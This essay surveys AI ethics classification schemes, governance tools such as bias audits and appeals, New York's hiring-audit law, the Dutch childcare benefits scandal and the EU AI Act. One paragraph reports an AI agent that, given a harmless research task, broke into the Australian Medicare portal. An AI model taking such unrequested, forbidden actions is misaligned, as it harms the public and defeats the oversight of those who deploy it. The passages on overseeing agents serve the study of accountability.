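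Inconclusive evidence is the least familiar of these. Suppose a bank checks 1,000 facts about past borrowers, none of which has anything to do with repayment, using a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. About 50 of the facts will seem to predict repayment. If the bank relies on them, it will refuse people for no good reason, even if its records are accurate and its formula is public. Checking another 1,000 such facts would add about 50 more false predictors. For this reason, *The ethics of algorithms* (Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021) warns that collecting more data can make the problem worse.

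Their paper updates the 2016 map by the same research group. They searched four databases for work published between November 2016 and March 2020, found 4,891 papers, reviewed 118 of them in full and kept all six concerns. That result is weaker support for the map than it may seem, because their search terms included "traceability", "fairness", "autonomy" and "transparency", which made them likely to find papers that fitted the categories they already had.

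A risk catalogue starts from existing lists of risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The team built it because writers on AI risk use the same name for different problems and different names for the same problem. For example, "privacy" can mean that a model does not leak its training data or that a government does not spy on people. The March 2026 version of the paper covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The home page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the database, puts the number of documents at 65, which omits the nine announced in the initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

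Slattery and colleagues could not fit causes and harms into one list, so they sorted the risks twice. Their Domain Taxonomy has seven broad kinds of harm, divided into 24 subdomains such as "unequal performance across groups". Their Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the result is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after people start using the system. Here, the loan app's promotion of expensive credit counts as human and intentional because a manager chose it.

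### Objects, subjects and the work of ethicists

Müller divided the field in 2020 by the machine's role. AI is an object when people make and use it as a tool, which raises questions about privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias and responsibility. It is a subject when the question is how the system itself ought to behave, or whether it could be a moral agent. All four of the loan applicant's complaints treat AI as an object, so only Müller's subheadings separate them. The main division instead helps people distinguish whether a bank should use a model from whether a model could do wrong.

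Müller based his 2020 chapter on his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. An earlier version of the entry used the same division as the chapter, but the 2026 revision no longer uses it as the main outline. The chapter had one section called "Autonomy & Responsibility". The revised entry has separate sections on human autonomy and on autonomous AI systems, which helps readers keep the two meanings of "autonomy" apart. But responsibility now shares a section with the moral status of machines, which is an odd place for advice on practical problems, such as a bank that won't correct its records.

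Ratti, in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, sorts the work that ethicists do, under three names that differ by only one word:

- Ethics *and* AI compares what a system does, and what it is for, with values that people already hold. A lawyer might ask whether a mortgage lender may exclude applicants on certain grounds.
- Ethics *in* AI builds values into the data, the training and the model. An engineer might choose a measure of equal treatment and adjust the lender's model to meet it.
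- Ethics *of* AI studies how a system and the activities around it change each other. A sociologist might study how automated lending affects couples who keep their finances in one name.

To illustrate the last of these, Ratti uses the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges social arrangements by what people are actually able to do and be. A bicycle lets someone do more in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, than in the Amazon forest. The benefit of credit scoring also depends on a person's circumstances. It helps people whose names are on their household's bills and mortgage much more than it helps a wife who has paid half of everything through her husband's account.

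Ratti argues that critics often judge one kind of work by the aims of another. Munn, for example, has called AI principles meaningless because they are too vague to apply. Ratti replies that principles are meant to guide a community as a constitution does, and that the community must then work out specific standards. A critic who expects a principle to specify what engineers should build is judging ethics and AI as if it were ethics in AI. Other critics complain that ready-made fairness tools rely on undefended value judgements. Ratti thinks someone other than the toolmaker should defend those judgements.

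This is a good reply to the complaint about vagueness. A bank cannot work out from "be fair" whether to equalise error rates, and the principle was never meant to settle that. But dividing up the work excuses each group only if somebody does the rest. If a bank publishes principles and nobody turns them into standards, Munn's complaint about the bank is fair. Munn also objects that companies face no consequences for ignoring their principles. Ratti mentions this objection but does not answer it, though he concedes that people who do ethics inside a company may struggle to persuade colleagues to accept limits that reduce profits.

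### Three questions about power

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, sorts objections by whether they concern what power is for, how people use it, or who holds it. For Lazar, one person has power over another if she can change his prospects, his options, or his beliefs and desires. The bank does all three when it refuses a loan, puts a cheaper one behind two menus and highlights an expensive one. The "what" question is about aims and outcomes. The "how" question is about procedures, such as treating like cases alike, giving reasons and letting people contest decisions. The "who" question is about whether the people deciding have the right to decide.

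A good answer to one question does not settle the others. A banker might lend wisely and fairly but follow no rules and hear no appeals. Her customers would have no protection if she changed her mind, and no way to hold her to account or influence her decisions. Lazar connects these objections to individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination. His example in *Lecture I* (2024) is the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's decisions about users' posts. He thinks the board's rulings often seem justified and its procedures impeccable, but that it has no authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally.

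His other example is contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic. Health officials in some countries wanted phone apps to feed into their own tracing of infected people's contacts. Google and Apple controlled the necessary Bluetooth protocol and chose a more private design that did not allow this. Lazar thinks the decision was not theirs to make, even if they struck the right balance between privacy and public health.

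Lazar does not hold every decision to all these standards. The "how" and "who" questions are most demanding when somebody governs, which means setting and enforcing rules for other people. They are easy to answer when a matter is properly up to one person, such as how you choose your friends.

Stone and Mittelstadt adopt Lazar's three questions but use "legitimacy" for the "who" question. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar uses it for the "how" question and calls the right to exercise power "authority". If a bank has the right to lend but offers no way to appeal its decisions, its lending may therefore be illegitimate in Lazar's sense but legitimate in Stone and Mittelstadt's.

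The "who" question can also have several answers for one system. Stone and Mittelstadt apply it to anyone whose choices about design, deployment or use substantially affect the people being judged. The bank may be entitled to decide who it lends its money to, but the outside developer that chose the model's target is not.

### Which problems deserve attention?

O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, sorts problems by whether they deserve ethicists' time. He has four groups:

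- Non-problems include the idea that superintelligent AI threatens human existence, and critical theorists' claims that AI is complicit in capitalism or racism.
- Non-serious problems are genuine but badly framed, and are not ethical priorities. They are bias, black boxes, job losses and privacy.
- Non-specific problems, such as carbon emissions, the exploitation of gig workers and misinformation, are serious but much wider than AI.
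- Real problems require ethical insight, and developers have some control over them. They include chatbots' false statements ending up in the training data of later models, as well as intellectual property, cybersecurity, defence and the lack of diversity in development teams.

People can do part of this sorting even if they disagree about how much a problem matters, because they can still investigate whether it is specific to AI and whether developers can do anything about it. O'Hara applies the first question inconsistently, since cybersecurity and intellectual property disputes are also much older than modern AI.

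Calling a problem non-serious is a judgement about priorities, and his reasons for it can be challenged. He says that critics of unintended discrimination overlook that algorithms also select for desirable qualities, such as being creditworthy. This might justify lending to fewer women than men overall. But it does not justify the unfair bank's turning away creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, because the women it wrongly refuses have the quality it is looking for.

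On black boxes, O'Hara argues that an organisation has to justify its decisions by its goals and its right to pursue them, and that how the machine produced its output matters less. Kroll makes a similar argument about the duties of whoever deploys a system. But justifying the bank's goals would not tell the applicant about the stray missed payment in her file. On privacy, O'Hara argues that using personal data without a legal basis is already illegal, and that calling a legal use unethical is not a strong ground for acting. This assumes the law is adequate. Anyone who wants a stricter law has to argue that something now legal is wrong.

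In January 2026, O'Hara dismissed the threat from superintelligence because he saw no evidence, beyond thought experiments, game theory and films, that such systems would have the power and inclination to pursue harmful goals. That June, an OpenAI agent with a harmless research task broke into the Australian Medicare portal. The agent did not threaten human existence, but it took a harmful step that nobody had asked for, which makes it harder to call the subject a non-problem.

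The revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that such rankings vary partly because people's sense of which problems are important often depends on where they come from. For example, racial discrimination is more prominent in some societies than in others, and people in rich and peaceful societies seem more concerned about superintelligence.

### The loan in six schemes

The table shows where the applicant's four complaints seem to belong in each scheme. Some of the placements are debatable.

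| Scheme | The bank refuses women more often | It gives no reasons | It steers her to costly credit | Nobody corrects the error in her file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and effects | Unfair outcomes | Inscrutable evidence | Transformative effects | Misguided evidence; perhaps traceability |
| Objects and subjects | Object (bias) | Object (opacity) | Object (manipulation) | Object (responsibility) |
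| Kinds of ethical work | Any of the three | Ethics and AI | Ethics and AI | Ethics and AI |
| Questions about power | What, or how | How | What | How |
| Priorities | Non-serious | Non-serious | Non-specific | Non-specific |
| Risk catalogue | Unequal performance, or unfair discrimination | Lack of transparency | Loss of autonomy, or manipulation | No clear place |

Several cells have two entries. Lazar's "what" question covers fair outcomes and his "how" question covers treating like cases alike, so a complaint about a bank's refusal of women applicants could come under either. Someone would have to ask the applicant whether she objects to the result or to the bank's use of different standards. The overlap is helpful here because it reveals an ambiguity in the complaint.

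Overlap is a bigger problem when people use a catalogue to count risks. Slattery and colleagues accept that a risk can belong to several of their domains, but they put each one only in the most relevant domain. If 40 risks involved both manipulation and loss of autonomy, the coders could count all 40 under either one and none under the other.

The schemes leave out the complaint about the uncorrected error. Traceability is about finding the cause of a harm, but Louis Marches knew why his bank was foreclosing and had a stamped coupon to prove the bank wrong. The catalogue mentions, under lack of transparency, that opacity makes accountability difficult, but it has no subdomain for a company that understands its mistake and does nothing. Müller counts something as a problem for ethics only if the right thing to do is unclear. Everybody agrees that a bank should correct a false record, so by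 this test the applicant, who still has no loan, may not have an ethical problem at all.

A customer's objection to software judging people at all is also hard to classify. Lazar's "who" question covers part of it, but the other schemes have no category for it. The revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that lists of risks will miss some concerns because not every ethical consideration is about consequences. A bank can lack the right to make a decision even if the decision harms no one. Lazar's scheme is incomplete too, because it can show that a decision-maker broke the rules but not who deserves blame for an accident or who should pay for it.

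The catalogue is still the best way to avoid missing a concern. The documents it draws on cover eight of its 24 subdomains on average, so a company that relied on one typical document would overlook about two thirds of them. The most thorough document covers 20. Only 3% of the documents discuss the welfare of AI systems, and 7% discuss risks from several AI systems interacting.

### Do two people sort alike?

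Nobody seems to have measured how often people agree when they sort complaints under any of these schemes. Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally tested whether independent users can apply their categories reliably. One reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where relevant.

They do report that two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 articles, or 91%, in a trial before the main screening. But the reviewers were deciding whether an article was relevant, not which category a risk belonged in. High agreement is also easy to get when most articles are irrelevant. If two people each rejected a random 90% of articles, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

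(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

With these assumed rejection rates, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. If two people instead sorted risks at random into 24 equally common subdomains, they would agree only about 4% of the time. Agreement on 60% of the risks would then give a kappa of 0.58. After correcting for chance, 60% agreement on subdomains could therefore be a slightly better result than 91% agreement on rejections.

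Published work gives a rough idea of how people might sort the same system differently. Ratti uses COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, as an example of ethics in AI, because ProPublica and its developer, Northpointe, disagreed about which measure of fairness to use. Stone and Mittelstadt use it to illustrate the "who" question, because it gave Northpointe influence over who goes to jail. Ratti treats the American algorithm that used healthcare costs to predict need as an example of a mismatch between a system and its surroundings, since cost reflects need only among people who can get care. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat it as an example of a badly chosen target. These views may all be right, because they concern different problems with the same system. A proper test would ask people to sort specific complaints, such as "the developer had no right to choose this threshold", instead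 of whole systems.

### From category to remedy

Lazar's questions are good for telling remedies apart. If people object to what the bank is doing, it has to change its aims or its results. If they object to how it decides, it may need to give reasons or hear appeals. If they object to who decides, somebody else must make the decision or authorise the bank to make it, because better decisions by the bank won't help. To meet Lazar's objection in the contact-tracing case, Google and Apple would have had to let public health authorities choose the design, and improving it themselves would not have been enough.

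The evidence map sorts the concerns less decisively. Tsamados and colleagues recommend independent checks on data when evidence is inconclusive and standard documentation for datasets when it is inscrutable, but they recommend audits for unfair results in both cases. They also point out that a remedy for one concern can worsen another. When a company reveals how its algorithm works, people with good technical skills may learn to game it while others can't, which creates a new inequality.

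Risk categories alone give little guidance on remedies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative keeps a separate database of mitigations. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that CSET and the Initiative's researchers have matched more than 1,000 governance documents to categories that include risks. A regulator can use these matches to find laws that mention a risk, but not to tell whether those laws reduce it.

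Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use training requirements for risks that humans cause and technical standards for risks that AI systems cause. This could go wrong in the loan case, where a coder might attribute the refusal to the AI system because it gave the applicant a low score. But managers had chosen the threshold, and a lower one would have got her the loan. No technical standard for the model would change that choice. The percentages in the Causal Taxonomy have a similar weakness. It attributes 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, based on how authors described the risks rather than how often each cause leads to harm.

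O'Hara's categories mostly determine who should act. He leaves bias to engineers, privacy to data protection law, and misinformation to society as a whole. For the real problems, he relies on the character of individual developers, because he thinks conscientious people who want to avoid doing wrong usually succeed. He admits that nobody can force developers to be virtuous.

A complaint that belongs in two categories may need two remedies. The evidence map points to the false entry in the applicant's file, which the credit bureau can delete, while Lazar's "how" question points to the missing appeal, which only the bank can provide. If the bureau deletes the entry, her score rises above the bank's threshold, but she still has no loan until someone at the bank reconsiders her application.

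## Which governance tool answers which concern

Legislators can give people rights over decisions made about them, and they can supervise whole systems. Kaminski (2019) argues in *Binary Governance* that they need to do both, because people want to regulate algorithms for three different reasons.

### Rights for individuals, supervision for systems

Instrumental concerns are about bad consequences, such as errors and discrimination, and they dominate the debate. Justificatory concerns are about whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate. Unlike a police officer, a speed camera can't consider whether rushing to a hospital excuses speeding. Dignitary concerns are about respect for the person, and *Binary Governance* distinguishes three versions. Some critics, mostly European, argue that letting a machine decide about people treats them as objects. Others object to judging someone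 by what similar people have done. The third objection is that profiling undermines autonomy, because it narrows the choices people see and, when done secretly, makes them easier to manipulate.

Kaminski then matches these concerns with remedies. Systemic regulation, such as technical standards, audits and oversight boards, suits the instrumental concerns, because bias and error usually show up as patterns across many decisions. It does not satisfy the dignitary and justificatory concerns, which Kaminski thinks only individual rights can fully address. Even if an audit proves that a bank's model is right about 98% of applicants, someone in the other 2% still wants a hearing, and even those the model judged correctly may want reasons. However, a woman who uses her right to an explanation will learn why the bank refused her, not how it treats women. Because neither approach alone serves all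 three concerns, Kaminski proposes a "binary" system that combines individual due process rights with collaborative governance, in which regulators and companies work out the detailed rules together.

*Technological Due Process* (Citron 2008) describes an earlier version of this in American administrative law. Agencies made general rules through a public process and gave individuals notice and a hearing before applying them. Each procedure made up for the limits of the other. Automated systems blur the two, because a programmer who misstates a rule in code has in effect made a new rule without giving the public a chance to comment.

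Kaminski expects the two halves of her system to sometimes help each other and sometimes conflict. Much of the difficulty comes from collaboration between regulators and companies, which tends to exclude everyone else. In her main example, the European Union's data protection law, companies largely keep their impact assessments to themselves or share them only with regulators. Individual rights to information then have to both help the person affected and let the public check on the company and its regulator. An explanation that suits one applicant may be of little use to a journalist investigating the whole system. Campaigners can piece together many people's explanations, but Kaminski warns that this takes a lot of time, money and coordination.

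A company will probably tell a regulator more about its mistakes if the regulator keeps them confidential, but the people harmed by those mistakes need to know about them to use their rights. Giving individuals more rights could therefore reduce companies' cooperation with regulators, and a legislature has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### Eight concerns and eight tools

Kaminski's instrumental category includes both bias and error, which need different tests, and her scheme barely addresses who should pay for harm. The table divides the concerns more finely, and its last column lists a popular tool that does not resolve each concern, however well people use it.

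| Concern | What would count as meeting it | Tool that can do so | Popular tool that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified disparities | The gap between groups has gone, or somebody has justified it | Bias audit, with a duty to act on the result | A letter explaining each refusal |
| Invalid predictions | Scores predict what the organisation says they predict | Validity test | Bias audit |
| Secrecy | The people who need the information have it | Disclosure | Human review behind closed doors |
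| A mistake about one person | Somebody hears her and can change the decision | Reasons and appeal | Publishing the source code |
| Manipulation | The system no longer exploits her weaknesses or steers her against her interests | Limits on manipulation | A disclosure in the small print |
| Uncompensated harm | The victim receives compensation | Liability rules | A code of ethics |
| Nobody answers | Somebody who can find out what happened has to explain it | Named duty-holder | Compensation alone |
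| Illegitimate power | Somebody entitled to decide does so, or nobody does | Prohibition, or public authorisation | A more accurate model |

The tools work as follows:

- A bias audit reveals gaps between groups, but it changes nothing unless somebody has to act on the result.
- A validity test compares a system's scores with what happened later, such as how well people did their jobs. In hiring this is hard to do thoroughly, because employers never find out how the people they rejected would have performed.
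- Disclosure gives information to applicants, regulators or the public.
- Reasons let a person find a mistake, and an appeal lets her take it to someone who can correct it. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people can contest a decision better if they understand why it is supposed to be correct than if they can inspect the algorithm's inner workings.
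- Limits on manipulation forbid certain designs, such as a preselected expensive loan, so customers don't have to notice the trick in order to avoid it.
- Liability rules decide who pays for harm.
- Naming a duty-holder means giving a task to a particular person or office before anything goes wrong, along with the power to carry it out.
- Prohibition stops a use of AI altogether. It does not depend on an organisation running its system well, but it also removes any benefits, and people may go back to an older method that was worse.

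The table has no row for culpability because no governance tool can create it. An investigation may reveal that somebody was at fault, but if nobody was, a law that punishes someone anyway does not make that person culpable.

### Hiring software and New York's audit law

Vendors of hiring software submit to bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that submit to independent tests of validity. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify applicants. It does not require a validity test. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial systems.

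The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking this particular law.

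Software that scored every applicant at random would do very well in such an audit. The law allows auditors to use artificial test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected did so. In some cases the auditors had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so their results described the generator and not the software.

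Even an audit of real applicants can miss a disparity. For software that gives scores, auditors report the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so the ratio between the groups is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, then 4% of the women and 16% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.25. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

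Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If *s* members of a group advanced out of *n* who applied, and another *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

In the example with 100 men and 100 women, 50 more applicants of unknown sex would make the result almost meaningless. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, and its ratio to the men's 50% could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The bounds assume that everyone with missing information belongs to the same group, which they acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants were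 distributed like the others, the figure was 28%.

Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one below it. Both descriptions can be accurate because each audit reports many ratios, for each sex, each race and combinations of the two. If an audit had 18 ratios and each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, 52% of audits would contain at least one. An employer can therefore choose the more flattering description.

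Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although over 98% of those companies used applicant tracking software, according to an industry report.

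These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. Local Law 144 applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a conclusion based on other factors. Two companies could use the same product, and only the one that gave it more weight would need an audit. Each company decides for itself whether the law applies to it. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders who find no audit cannot tell whether the employer has ignored the law or is exempt.

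Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a year of one continuing violation. An audit showing a large disparity could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that costs far more. The disclosure requirement therefore discourages the companies with the worst results, whose audits would be most useful, from publishing them.

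The city did little to counteract this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's review of the agency that enforces the law. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. Operators at the city's helpline also misdirected 75% of the staff's test calls about hiring software.

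Enforcement may now improve. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more staff and money, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. The law has also had some effect without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools, which did applicants no harm if the software worked no better than chance.

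But better enforcement would produce more bias audits, not validity tests. Some older discrimination law comes closer to requiring validity tests. Burrows (2026), who used to chair the federal agency for equal employment, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is whether it measures what the job requires. In a typical case, though, that test applies only after somebody has shown that the device disadvantages a group, so worthless software that rejects every group at the same rate would escape it.

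A validity test would not deal with every objection either. Narayanan thinks the main harm of these tools is that they demean applicants, who have to work out how to perform for a machine to get a job. Employers use them mostly to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who design such tools. An audit of a single product would not detect that difference. If he is right, the remedy is to stop using some of these tools, even if they predict job performance slightly better than chance.

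### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance, which the tax authority pays in advance and checks later. Over more than a decade, the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Many had made only a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature or failing to prove they had paid their own share of the fees. The authority demanded the whole year's allowance back, often tens of thousands of euros, and refused payment plans to parents it accused of acting deliberately. Families went into debt, and some lost their homes.

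From 2013, a learning algorithm helped choose which claims officials should check. For some years, one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how officials reviewed the claims with the highest risk scores by hand, with no information about why the scores were high. Parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its findings as *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the prime minister and his cabinet resigned the following month.

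One complaint is about discrimination. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A bias audit could have shown that the algorithm sent more foreign parents for checks, and the tax authority could have removed nationality as an input. That would have reduced the risk to foreign parents, but a parent who had forgotten a signature would still have owed the full amount.

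Secrecy was a separate problem, because parents who did not know which document was missing could not send it in. If the authority had told parents what it thought was wrong, many could have corrected the mistake within days, even if officials had chosen their claims for a discriminatory reason.

Narayanan uses the scandal as an example of missing procedural protections, since governments have often relied on flawed data to accuse people of welfare fraud without letting them appeal. For an appeal to work, the person who hears it must be able to change the result. Dutch parents had a formal right to go to court, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's view that the law required it to reclaim everything. Parents could still lose because the judges thought they had no power to reduce the debt.

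The failure to answer for the harm lasted longest. In 2017 a legal adviser inside the tax authority warned that it had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. A named official with a duty to investigate such warnings and the power to stop debt collection might have prevented years of harm. The government later offered victims at least €30,000 each, which partly compensated them but did not establish who had ignored the warnings. The cabinet's resignation was a form of political accountability, but it also left open which individuals deserved blame.

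These four complaints leave out the rule that a small mistake could cost a family its whole allowance. People made that rule, and officials would have applied it even if they had selected claims at random. The algorithm influenced who suffered, and the rule did much to determine how badly they suffered. A government that had fixed its algorithm, published its criteria and appointed a responsible official would still have needed to change the rule.

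### One reviewer with three jobs

Dutch officials checked the flagged claims by hand, so the system had human oversight. Legislators and companies often rely on a human reviewer to catch the machine's errors, make sure somebody has considered the person affected, and take responsibility if something goes wrong. A reviewer may do one of these well and still be bad at the others.

The evidence on catching errors is discouraging. Narayanan cites a study of judges who could override an algorithm's predictions about defendants. Only 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently by using information it did not have. He also cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues that combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. People tended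 to improve the results when they were better than the AI at the task, and to make them worse when they were not.

This is partly because monitoring is tedious. Baum, Kiener and colleagues note in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that supervisors' attention drifts and that they get used to anomalies. But even an attentive reviewer can do harm if most of the system's decisions are correct. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who spots 60% of the mistakes corrects 30 of them. If she also overturns 10% of the correct decisions, she adds 95 new mistakes, and the total rises from 50 to 115.

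Now suppose she reviews only the cases that people appeal. If 100 people appeal and the system was wrong about 40 of them, she corrects 24 mistakes and adds 6, so the total number of mistakes falls from 50 to 32. Appeals help because people often know when a decision about them rests on a false record. They don't help people who don't realise they can appeal or don't have the time. A bank that relied on appeals would still need to test its system for errors that nobody reports.

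Studies of accuracy may underrate human reviewers, because people sometimes override a prediction for reasons other than doubting it. Narayanan points to research in which judges departed from risk scores because they considered young defendants less culpable. A judge who releases a 19-year-old may agree that he is likely to reoffend. If he does, researchers will count her decision as an error, although she was not trying to make a prediction. Officials have also altered the data they enter into a system to get a result they think is just. That may help the person in front of them, but it makes the system's records less reliable and hides the need to change the rule.

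The second job, showing respect, has little to do with how often the reviewer is right. On one view Kaminski describes, people should not have to accept a decision based only on what others like them have done. A reviewer can meet this objection by listening to the applicant and considering facts that the system left out. Approving a score she doesn't understand, as Dutch officials had to, does not meet it. Showing respect takes time and discretion, and organisations often automate decisions to avoid paying for them.

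Finding someone to blame is the easiest of the three jobs to fake. Narayanan describes vendors who sell software by promising full automation, then, when something goes wrong, point to fine print requiring a human to always make the final decision. The customer's employee takes the blame, becoming what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", and the vendor has no more reason to improve the software than before.

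AI agents make reviewing harder still, because they take many small steps instead of making one decision. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. If she approved every reply, she might as well write them herself, but if she looked only at monthly totals, she would not notice that the agent had been slightly too open with journalists about unpublished work.

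Their solution moves much of the oversight to before the agent starts. The research leader writes down rules, values and limits, and when the agent has to stop and ask her, such as when a message mentions unpublished results. Afterwards she inspects the logs and revises her instructions. If something goes wrong, investigators can trace it to different people by asking whether she gave poor instructions, the developers translated them badly into the agent's settings, the agent failed to comply, or nobody inspected the logs properly.

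Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets the instructions is answerable for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. This follows Kiener's account of the lorry driver, so a victim would have someone to question but not to blame. The argument is philosophical and does not show how well people can write such instructions in practice. The research leader would have to foresee that journalists might ask about unpublished work. If she could foresee everything of that kind, she would have less need for oversight.

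### Three causes of persistent harm

Narayanan thinks campaigns against biased algorithms have done little to prevent harm, and he groups the reasons under three root causes. Each cause needs a different remedy.

Sometimes a disparity is a symptom of a broken institution. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor suspect that employers buy doubtful hiring software because it is cheap and they have no good way of identifying the best workers anyway. Narayanan calls a bias audit of such software a bandage for a bandage. The remedy is to reform the underlying practice, such as hiring, which requires people who know the institution well. He admits that such reform movements, including the one for criminal justice, have a mixed record.

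In other cases people lack procedural protections, as the Dutch parents did. They need explanations, appeals and corrections while the system is in use, and testing beforehand cannot replace these. Organisations resist providing these protections more than they resist reducing statistical disparities, because the protections require staff. Narayanan would like more research on how much human involvement is worth paying for. For example, a slightly more accurate model might not be worth using if it were so hard to explain that appeals took twice as long.

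The remaining cases involve political disagreement. In 2016 an investigation found that white residents of some American cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen neighbourhoods by cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuated older racial inequalities, but he doubts that scholars can settle how much a private company must do to remedy them. He would leave that to democratic politics, and thinks researchers who want more redistribution should persuade the public instead of building it into a definition of fairness.

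The causes can overlap, which limits how useful this sorting is as a guide. The Dutch scandal involved missing protections and a harsh rule that legislators and judges had supported, so fixing it would have taken political change as well as better appeals. A political majority may also be content with a system that mistreats a minority, which is one reason people want rights that do not depend on persuading the public.

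Defenders of bias audits can reply that measuring disparities has led to corrections, and Narayanan himself gives examples. Besides Amazon's recruitment software and the British police tool, he mentions a system Facebook introduced to reduce disparities in who sees certain advertisements, although he also cites an outside evaluation as a reason for caution. He credits the campaigners with these results because he thinks companies and governments would not have acted without public scrutiny and the threat of legal action. Amazon's software seems to be an exception, since Reuters reported in 2018 that the company's own specialists had found the bias and that it had already dropped the project.

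In each of these cases, somebody identified a specific problem with one system, and the organisation that ran it could act on it. None of the corrections came from an audit like New York's, which an employer commissions, pays for and may leave unpublished by deciding that the law does not apply. Amazon could also act on the specific problem identified in its same-day delivery service. Within weeks of the investigation, it announced that it would extend the service to excluded neighbourhoods in Boston, New York and Chicago, although nobody had settled how much a company owes for its country's past.

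## What European and American law provides for each concern

Amazon acted after bad publicity, but a borrower who is refused a loan can rarely create that on her own. She depends on what the law requires her bank to do, which varies with her complaint and where she lives.

In the European Union (EU), she could turn to discrimination law, data protection law or the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and gives people rights over the use of their personal data. The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though its rules take effect at different times. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. The Act calls a system's developer the "provider".

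Most rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days before that date the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendment became law only about nine months after it was proposed.

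| AI Act article | What it requires | Whom it binds | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No harmful manipulation, among other bans | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| 10 | Examining data for bias | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Instructions for deployers | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
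| 50 | Telling people they are dealing with AI | Mostly providers | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Explaining individual decisions | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, with doubts discussed below |

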